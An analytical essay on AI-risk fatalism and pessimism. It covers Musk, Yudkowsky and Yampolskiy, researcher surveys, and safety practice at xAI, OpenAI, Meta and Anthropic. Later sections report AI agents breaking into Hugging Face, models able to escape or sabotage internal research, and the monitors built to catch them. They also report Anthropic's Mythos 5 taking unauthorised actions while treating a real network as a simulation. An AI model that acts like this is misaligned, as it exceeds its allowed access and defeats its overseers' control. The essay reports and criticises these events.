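Musk's best-known statement of resignation, "Let's enjoy the ride", comes from an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, at a Tesla factory in Texas. They recorded it on 20 July 2026, and The Economist published it on 23 July (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, the day after the recording, so Musk wasn't reacting to that news.

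Musk told Minton Beddoes that he couldn't see any way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He added that he sometimes thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This is his clearest change of mind. In 2023 he would have paused AI if he could, but by 2026 he wasn't sure he would want to. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies are developing the AI and the robots.

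Some reports, such as IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*, say that Musk repeated his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. In the published part of the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Minton Beddoes mentioned the figure, and Musk said only that the risk wasn't zero. When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe and said that if that is how things end, "it really is all about the journey". She replied that ten years is not very long. The end of the universe in the extremely distant future is no reason to accept a serious chance of dying by 2036.

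Musk then said that people could only try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". (The transcript credits this remark to the interviewer, but the speaker then describes founding OpenAI, so it must be Musk's.) He had meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. Instead it sped AI up, and so did Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", and that he could either be sad about it or join in.

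This is weak evidence that people are powerless. By Musk's own account, his decision in 2015 helped create two of the leading AI companies. One person can therefore greatly change the course of AI, even if he dislikes the result.

In the same interview, Musk asked for a new safety measure, under which the leading companies would talk every few weeks and give each other a week or two to inspect new models before release. Governments would act only if a company was ignoring a problem. He wanted Chinese laboratories to take part and the system to start "immediately". A thorough fatalist would have no reason to ask for any of this. xAI didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which six other companies already shared information about threats, so Musk could have begun by joining it.

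### Musk's support for pacing

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September. Musk shared it within an hour and wrote "Dario is right", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* Headlines such as *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) presented Musk as supporting a slowdown.

Musk's support doesn't strictly contradict his statement in July that he couldn't stop AI, because Amodei wants companies and governments to slow it together. But his three words of support don't show which parts of the plan he accepts, or what he would do at xAI.

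Musk soon sounded resigned again. In a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, released on 20 October, he said that the danger remained but that no individual could halt a worldwide race. He thought it better to take part and try to push AI in a good direction than to watch, according to a Chinese translation republished by the news site Huxiu. Rediff's *Brave new world* reports that when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI in early November, Musk replied "It's a Brave New World", which could have meant approval, mockery or indifference. On 1 December he suggested that humans might serve as a safeguard if digital minds proved unreliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*.

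Musk therefore sees AI progress as inevitable, but is only occasionally fatalistic about its outcome. When he says nobody can stop AI, he usually means that no single person can, which leaves open what several companies or a government could do.

### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is far more pessimistic than Musk but much less resigned. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. Because of the date, readers could take it as a joke, but the pessimism was real. He thought humanity wouldn't solve alignment in time and its chance of survival was close to zero. He still suggested that people keep working and try to die with dignity, by which he meant having improved the chance of survival.

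He measured dignity in "bits". People earn one bit each time they double humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance that it survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. The second improvement would save far more people on average, so bits are a poor measure of how much good somebody has done. But people who start from a very low chance can use them to see that they are making progress.

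Yudkowsky also warned readers against assuming something convenient about the problem because it otherwise looked hopeless, and against doing something drastic and unethical because they felt they had nothing to lose.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied that people should instead "play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing hand. The two men recommend much the same work, but Ladish's phrase keeps attention on winning. Tired people may give up if the slogan is that they are going to die.

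Yudkowsky later put his effort into politics. In March 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that a six-month pause was too weak. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by military action. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky expects disaster if people build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but he differs from a fatalist because he thinks they could decide not to build it.

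Some pessimists work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make human extinction from AI less likely, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

### Yampolskiy's argument that permanent control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of disaster above 99 per cent if people build superintelligence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. Its main steps are:

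1. AI systems will keep improving and will eventually rewrite their own code, while malicious people interact with them.
2. Keeping such a system safe for ever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, then keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
3. Nobody has ever managed this with complex software. (Yampolskiy left this step unstated, and Koçak and colleagues supplied it.)
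4. A mathematical check that a program behaves as it should can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the program changes itself.
5. A program that changes itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, where the check doesn't cover them.
6. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, but not from extinction.
7. Permanent control of superintelligence is therefore impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

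The last step's comparison with a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out, is too strong because no known law rules out an AI that stays safe. The main objection is that the argument shows only that nobody can *guarantee* safety. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand for a century either, but most bridges do. The lack of a guarantee is compatible with a 99 per cent chance of disaster or a 1 per cent chance.

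Yampolskiy can answer that even a small risk adds up if people face it every year. If the chance of losing control is 1 per cent a year, humanity has only a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for a century. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total for all time is only about 2 per cent. Lasting safety is therefore possible with imperfect software if the yearly risk falls fast enough. Yampolskiy's first step gives a reason to doubt that it will, because the systems would keep getting more capable.

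Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with one by Yann LeCun, who expects countermeasures to keep up. LeCun thinks, for example, that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter does. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from its failures.

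Yampolskiy argues that nobody could control a superintelligence forever. Even if he is right, fatalism doesn't follow. He concludes that people shouldn't build one and should stick to AI designed for specific tasks.

### The idle argument and the doctor

Ancient philosophers already knew an argument for doing nothing, which they called the idle argument. Cicero records it in *On Fate*, written in 44 BC. Suppose that you are ill:

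1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. Calling a doctor is therefore pointless.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that some events are fated together. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, you may be fated to recover *because* you call a doctor. The mistake is to say "whether or not", which implies that the doctor makes no difference.

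The reply works even if every event is fixed in advance. Someone who thinks the future of AI is already settled still has no reason to skip a safety test, because the test may be one of the causes of a good outcome.

None of the people above makes the whole idle argument. Musk comes closest when he answers a question about the next ten years by talking about the end of the universe. He more often says that he can't stop AI, which isn't the idle argument, because it might be true and he often adds that he wants to reduce the danger. Chrysippus's reply doesn't establish how much any particular action would help, which has to be judged from evidence.

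### What one percentage point is worth

An action is worth taking if

(how much it reduces the chance of disaster × what the disaster would cost) − what the action costs

is more than zero. The starting risk doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose that one safety measure cuts the chance of extinction from 90 to 89 per cent, and another cuts it from 10 to 9. With 8 billion people alive, the results are:

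| | High starting risk | Low starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction before and after | 90%, then 89% | 10%, then 9% |
| Expected deaths before | 7.2 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Expected deaths after | 7.12 billion | 0.72 billion |
| Lives saved on average | 80 million | 80 million |
| Share of the danger removed | About 1% | 10% |

Both measures save the same number of people on average, although the second feels more useful because it removes a tenth of the danger. A pessimist who thinks the chance of disaster is 90 per cent therefore has as much reason to take the first measure as an optimist has to take the second. A fatalist believes that the first number in the rule is zero for every possible action. That is a much bolder claim than putting the risk at 90 per cent, because it covers every test, law and treaty that anyone might try.

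Pessimism can still weaken the case for acting when survival depends on several things going right, because a person who expects some of them to go wrong has less reason to work on the rest. Suppose that researchers must find a reliable way to control AI and every developer must use it. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, humanity's chance of survival is 1 per cent, and doubling the researchers' chance of success adds only 1 percentage point. If the developers had a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the same research would add 9 points. Yet with 8 billion lives at stake, even 1 point is worth 80 million lives in expectation.

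### The best case for resignation

An engineer at a frontier developer who thinks disaster is likely could leave in protest, but the company may replace her within a month. She would lose her salary and perhaps some friends, and she would never find out whether her decision made anyone safer.

Cutting the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, even though nobody could measure a change that small. So the fact that her effect is too small to detect isn't a good reason for her to stay. A better reason is that she may not know whether leaving would help or do harm. Her replacement might care less about safety. Musk founded OpenAI partly to make AI safer, and he now thinks it made AI arrive sooner. If an action seems as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, so it isn't worth even a small sacrifice.

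This argument is respectable, but it isn't fatalism, because it concerns what one person can know and do. Its conclusion would change if she found a more promising action, such as reporting a skipped safety test. She could also be right to stop worrying, since being miserable doesn't lower the risk, and Musk's advice to enjoy the ride is sensible in that respect. The Stoics would have agreed that people should calmly accept what they can't change, but they would still have called a doctor when they were sick.

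### Someone who runs a frontier developer

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of blowing up. A passenger can do nothing once the doors close, but the head of the rocket company can delay the launch, look for the fault and fix it. Musk runs one of the companies that build AI, yet he talks about it as though he were a passenger.

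His influence is easy to see. The Economist reports that he holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and that he has 240 million followers on X. Rediff reports that he spent around $250 million on Republican candidates for Congress in 2026. He can't stop AI alone, but he could delay an xAI model, pay for more testing, allow embedded evaluators or support a particular law.

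Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000 by spending $1 billion on testing and safety research. That would save 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. If the reduction were only one in a million, each life would cost $125,000, still far less than the several million dollars per life that American regulators accept when they assess safety rules. A leader who believes the danger is 10 per cent or more would have to be very sure the money would achieve nothing before calling it wasted.

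A leader also has less reason than the engineer to doubt whether acting would help or do harm. Starting another AI company to make AI safer can easily backfire, as Musk found. Testing a model more thoroughly before release is less likely to backfire, and a chief executive can order research into whether a safety measure would help or do harm. A rival might overtake a company that slows down alone, but that risk doesn't justify refusing to talk to competitors about safety, or refusing to let them inspect a model when they offer the same in return.

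Leaders may also influence each other. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators shortly after Amodei made the same promise, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's essay may not be the only reason, because Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Still, a public commitment from one company makes it harder for the next to say that nobody else would join.

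Musk can't easily claim that investors won't allow such spending, as another chief executive might. He told The Economist that he keeps control of SpaceX so that it will pursue a colony on Mars even if this lowers short-term profits, and he could use the same voting control to hold back a model that he thought was dangerous.

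## How common these views are, and what their holders disagree about

Musk, Huang and Andreessen are much better known than most AI developers and may not be typical of them. Surveys give a rough idea of how many researchers fear a catastrophe, but are less informative about whether researchers think anyone can prevent one. No published survey seems to measure fatalism directly.

### What researchers tell surveys

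AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent because some people gave very high figures.

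The median in 2023 was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers were asked that year what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The doubling since then doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are more worried, because a change in wording can move the median just as far. AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four slightly different ways in 2023, and one version already produced a median of 10 per cent, according to its *FAQ*.

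Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of respondents in the latest wave answered 1 per cent or less, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Mechanize, whose founders call full automation inevitable, sponsored his post. The answers do vary widely, but about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1 per cent. If the disaster were extinction, a 1 per cent chance would mean 80 million deaths on average. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists two personal estimates far outside the middle half of the survey's answers, LeCun's at below 0.01 per cent and Yampolskiy's at 99.9 per cent.

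Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. If those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up half of the respondents but only a third of everyone contacted. Nobody knows whether this happened, or whether sceptics were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised how the 2023 wave framed its question. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write 5 per cent because answering zero seems arrogant.

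In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?", leaving the question open to avoid suggesting an answer (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The team's own summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they are not. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent thought the two about equal, and 9 per cent saw more risks.

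The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about a more ordinary problem and still think AI could lead to catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

Both surveys date from 2024, and only small polls cover opinion since the break-ins of 2026. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to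 humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent not at all plausible.

In the poll, supporters of a slowdown or halt outnumbered supporters of the current pace by about two to one, which is hard to explain by chance alone. But the poll can't prove that most researchers want to slow down. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and these researchers answered a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's alarming resignation from Anthropic.

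In November, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg estimated the risk at between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to give a figure. People in that last group may not show up in surveys that report only percentages.

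### How a survey could find fatalists

To find fatalists, researchers would have to ask survey respondents for two probabilities: the chance of disaster if companies carry on as they are, and the chance if governments adopt a specific measure, such as mandatory tests. A fatalist would give the same figure both times, while someone who is only pessimistic could give a lower figure the second time.

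AI Impacts asks researchers for a single figure, which combines their view of the danger with a guess about how people will respond to it. As one of Hanania's readers points out, some low estimates may assume that governments will restrict AI in time. The organisers of a public event at Harvard came closer to separating the two by adding the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question. Their audience's average answer was 50.5 per cent. But people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the added word may explain little of the difference between their answers and the researchers'.

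Researchers in the Cybernews poll who want AI slowed presumably think that slowing it would help, so they are probably not fatalists. The quarter who would keep the current pace could include optimists, accelerationists and fatalists. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher's account, mentions colleagues who expect AI to surpass people at every mental task soon but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". They may be resigned, or they may expect things to go well.

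### Interviews with researchers

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why experts disagree about AI risk. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. They may worry less because they haven't read about the danger, or they may not read about it because they consider it imaginary.

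Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, and nine were academics. When asked how worried they were about AI that automates AI research, compared with other AI risks, 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks, often because it would make every other danger arrive faster. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

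The sample probably leans towards people who are worried about AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through other participants' recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the study. Their counts are rough too. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their best research models increasingly for internal use, but in the main text the figure is half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

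All the current frontier staff said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and their managers encouraged it. Academics were more doubtful, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Frontier staff attributed the difference to having seen more closely how fast AI had improved. Sceptics pointed out that frontier companies have investors to impress. Believers are also more likely to join such companies, so working there may not be what convinced them.

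The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Some said that a precise threshold, such as a test score, soon stops matching the danger it is meant to indicate. Others worried that setting a threshold too early would block useful work. Nearly all preferred measures that make companies more open about what they are building. A researcher can therefore fear self-improving AI and still oppose the capability thresholds that Amodei and Altman now propose.

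### What company employees have signed and said

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Coxon claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He knew many of them but hadn't polled them. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but his view is far from fatalist, since he said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the risk. Palisade admits that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

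The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* has far more signatures, over a thousand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alone employ over 10,000 people, so the signers are probably about a tenth of the staff or fewer. True support could be anywhere from that share to nearly everyone. Employees who didn't sign may have thought the danger was exaggerated, wanted a complete halt and found the statement too weak, feared for their jobs, or never opened the email.

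The signers agreed only that the US government should support work on tools for pacing. They didn't say how likely a disaster is, or promise to give anything up. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a stronger commitment, a pledge by researchers at American and Chinese companies to walk out if a set condition is met. A thousand signatures on that pledge would be much better evidence of how strongly employees feel, because keeping it could cost them their salaries.

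### How the arguments of optimists and pessimists differ

Counting worried people doesn't explain why others aren't worried. Koçak and colleagues looked for the reasons in the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews scientists and technology leaders for hours at a time. They used episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and proceeded in five steps:

1. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third merged the summaries.
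2. The models broke each summary into conclusions and the premises supporting them, and supplied premises that the guest had left unsaid.
3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true.
5. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers settled a root.

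On existential risk they found 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. That makes 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs. Koçak and colleagues removed 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person, and the models judged that 7,526 of the rest contradicted each other. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the last two columns of this table would match:

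| Type of premise | Example from LeCun or Yampolskiy | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
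| Definition | Permanent control of AI amounts to a "perpetual safety machine" | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern causes or forecasts, though well under half of the premises do. Between LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models identified three root disagreements. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is a factual question about whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about disasters that allow no second attempt. Four more disagreements follow from the first, so agreeing about the speed of AI progress would resolve much of their dispute.

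This is fairly hopeful, because evidence can change people's forecasts more easily than their values. Koçak and colleagues cite another project, in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had opposing experts work together for months. That project also traced the dispute to disagreements about forecasts and causes, but the experts' views hardly moved closer together.

The result depends partly on how people talk. Speakers often begin with facts that nobody disputes, which would lower the share of factual disagreements whatever the subject. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern in arguments about jobs and about AI companions. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer over 40 per cent of the value premises.

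Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments for 30 guests and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But they worked from the models' summaries, and their check didn't cover the later step of finding disagreements.

A podcast is also a poor sample of opinion. Fridman chooses his guests, and one guest can supply several conclusions, so the count of 106 against 87 doesn't show that most experts are pessimists. An argument from 2018 counts as much as one from 2026, although the most common optimistic argument, that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence soon, may have lost supporters since 2018. The label "pessimistic" covers both people who want a treaty and people who have given up.

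### What evidence could change their minds

The first dispute is about how soon and how suddenly danger would come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey. Researchers may have revised their forecasts because of recent progress, or they may be repeating an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

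*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of how suddenly AI might advance, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, who have a strong record on other subjects, gave 8 per cent. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18 per cent if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so that milestone would be useful to watch for. If AI reached it and progress stayed steady, that would support LeCun's side. But outsiders might not know AI had reached it if companies keep their best research models private.

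People also disagree about whether humans can correct AI's failures. After each incident, a developer could publish how long the repair took and whether the fault came back in the next, more capable model. Repairs that kept getting faster and faults that stayed fixed would support LeCun and Ng, while faults that returned in more dangerous forms would support Yampolskiy. Neither record could fully settle the question, because surviving a hundred small failures doesn't prove that people would survive a very large one.

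People who agree about the danger disagree about whether coordination can work. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Irving thinks that companies exaggerate this obstacle and could simply stop. The best evidence that coordination can work would be a company or country that kept a promise against its own interest while a rival pulled ahead, or inspectors who caught a violation in time. The paper also suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best remedies. The answers would be contradictory, according to the paper, but a few points of agreement would give negotiators somewhere to start.

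Successionists disagree with everyone else about what is worth preserving. A reliable test for consciousness would help resolve this disagreement, because some successionists would no longer support successors that felt nothing. But no experiment could show that people ought to make way for a machine, even if it passed the test.

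## How leaders' attitudes show in company safeguards

A chief executive's opinion about AI risk affects other people only if it changes what the company does. A leader might spend little on preventing a disaster because they think nobody can prevent it, because they think the danger is imaginary, or because they are racing to catch up. Comparing xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic gives some idea of how much a leader's beliefs matter.

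### How a belief can reach the laboratory

Chief executives rarely decide in person how engineers test a model. Their views can still affect the tests in several ways:

1. They set budgets, so they decide how many people work on safety and how much computing power those people get.
2. They choose launch dates, and so determine how long testers have.
3. They decide who may stop a release, and whether they can overrule that person.
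4. They decide what the company publishes about its models and tests.
5. They respond to employees who object, and other employees notice.

Outsiders can read what a company publishes, including its rules on who may stop a release. They usually learn about budgets and deadlines from current or former staff, who may know a lot but may also have fallen out with the company. The company's own account is biased in its favor.

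### xAI

xAI's record suggests that leaders who worry about AI don't always run careful companies. Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, but in July 2025 his company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers describe a new model's abilities, limits and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. The company didn't answer Nolan's questions about a report. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

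xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", though Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports were ready. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release.

xAI published a risk management framework on the same day. Unlike many such documents, it included numbers. To be released, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check a limit like that, but a model could lie in 49 per cent of the test's cases and still pass.

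A leader's opinions can also enter a product directly. Users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI said that the model, reasoning that it had no opinions of its own, searched for what Musk or the company might have said. xAI changed Grok's instructions and published the details.

A worse failure followed at the turn of the year, when users of X, the social network owned by xAI, had Grok digitally undress real women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, mentions reports that Grok produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Musk wrote in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X first limited the image tool to paying customers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Preventing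 such edits doesn't require knowing how to control superintelligence, so fatalism about extinction is a poor explanation for this failure.

Two former employees suggested another explanation to The Verge in February 2026. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said that Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because he sees safety as a kind of censorship. Both were anonymous, and their accounts may not represent the whole company. Musk answered such criticism by writing that safety is everybody's job at xAI, and that separate safety departments have no power and exist to calm outsiders. He thereby conceded part of the complaint, that xAI had no strong safety department. The index's reviewers, who worked from public evidence, couldn't find one either.

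xAI, which MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists under its new name, SpaceXAI, still has a framework. The reviewers found that it describes threats usefully but doesn't give anyone clear authority to act on them. They called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. xAI also ignored the institute's questionnaire in 2026, after answering the earlier ones. In its favour, it has published many of the system prompts that guide Grok's behaviour, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't do for their models. It began in 2025, after two unauthorised changes to those prompts, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements.

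### OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years to learn how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving the promised fifth. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

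The promise and the closure are on public record, but the figures for computing power come from insiders. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount set aside would have been a smaller share of its computing power each year. A fifth of the 2023 total would fall to 2 per cent if the company's computing power grew tenfold.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One of the newspaper's eight sources, all familiar with the tests, said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can speed up some tests, such as putting 10,000 questions to a model overnight, but a person trying to trick the model in a new way still needs time to think.

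OpenAI gave more recent information in its answers to the institute's questionnaire, which date from before the Hugging Face break-in. It said the longest continuous access any outside tester had to its latest flagship model before release was between two and three weeks. That is better than a few days, but it is the maximum, whereas the newspaper's sources described hurried cases.

Three other answers are more worrying:

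- Outsiders finished testing the model only after OpenAI's own staff had been using it widely.
- OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to tell any authority if a model exceeded the level of risk that its framework calls unacceptable.
- It recognised that a model with strong hacking skills might be able to escape or sabotage research while in use inside the company, and said that it was speeding up work on safeguards.

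OpenAI therefore understood this kind of danger weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so its leaders' beliefs were not the cause of the failure, or at least not the only cause.

The company has since put more resources into monitoring its models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and stop the work automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Before the break-in, OpenAI already used one of its best models to read the full record of its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning. Both measures use computing power that could have gone into products. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but told Nolan that serious controls to prevent such incidents "still seem to be missing".

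When asked how many of its technical staff work mainly on safety, OpenAI listed eight areas of research but gave no number. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the share of staff working mainly on safety has grown since 2023.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is less worried than Musk or Altman about losing control of AI, and he opposes a coordinated slowdown. Meta nevertheless delayed its Muse agent over safety and security. *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." Delaying a consumer product has a real cost, but Zuckerberg didn't say what the tests had found. The problem may have been an ordinary fault, such as an agent leaking its user's passwords, rather than anything that could lead to a catastrophe.

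Meta's safety framework has improved. The institute's reviewers praised its account of how people might misuse a model and noted new provisions on loss of control. Meta has also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down. But the reviewers thought the framework was weak on chemical and biological weapons, and they criticized Meta for keeping its thresholds secret and giving its board no stated power over releases.

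Meta's treatment of critics is harder to defend. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, wrote a memoir about the company. Meta took her to arbitration over an agreement she had signed when she left, and the arbitrator barred her from promoting the book. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her book isn't about tests of AI models, but an AI researcher at Meta who is thinking of speaking out will know about her case.

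### Anthropic

Amodei writes about catastrophic risk more than any other chief executive in the industry, but his company, Anthropic, still failed at a basic laboratory security task. In one of two incidents the company reported in late July 2026, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model kept treating its environment as a simulation even after it came across evidence that it had reached the real internet.

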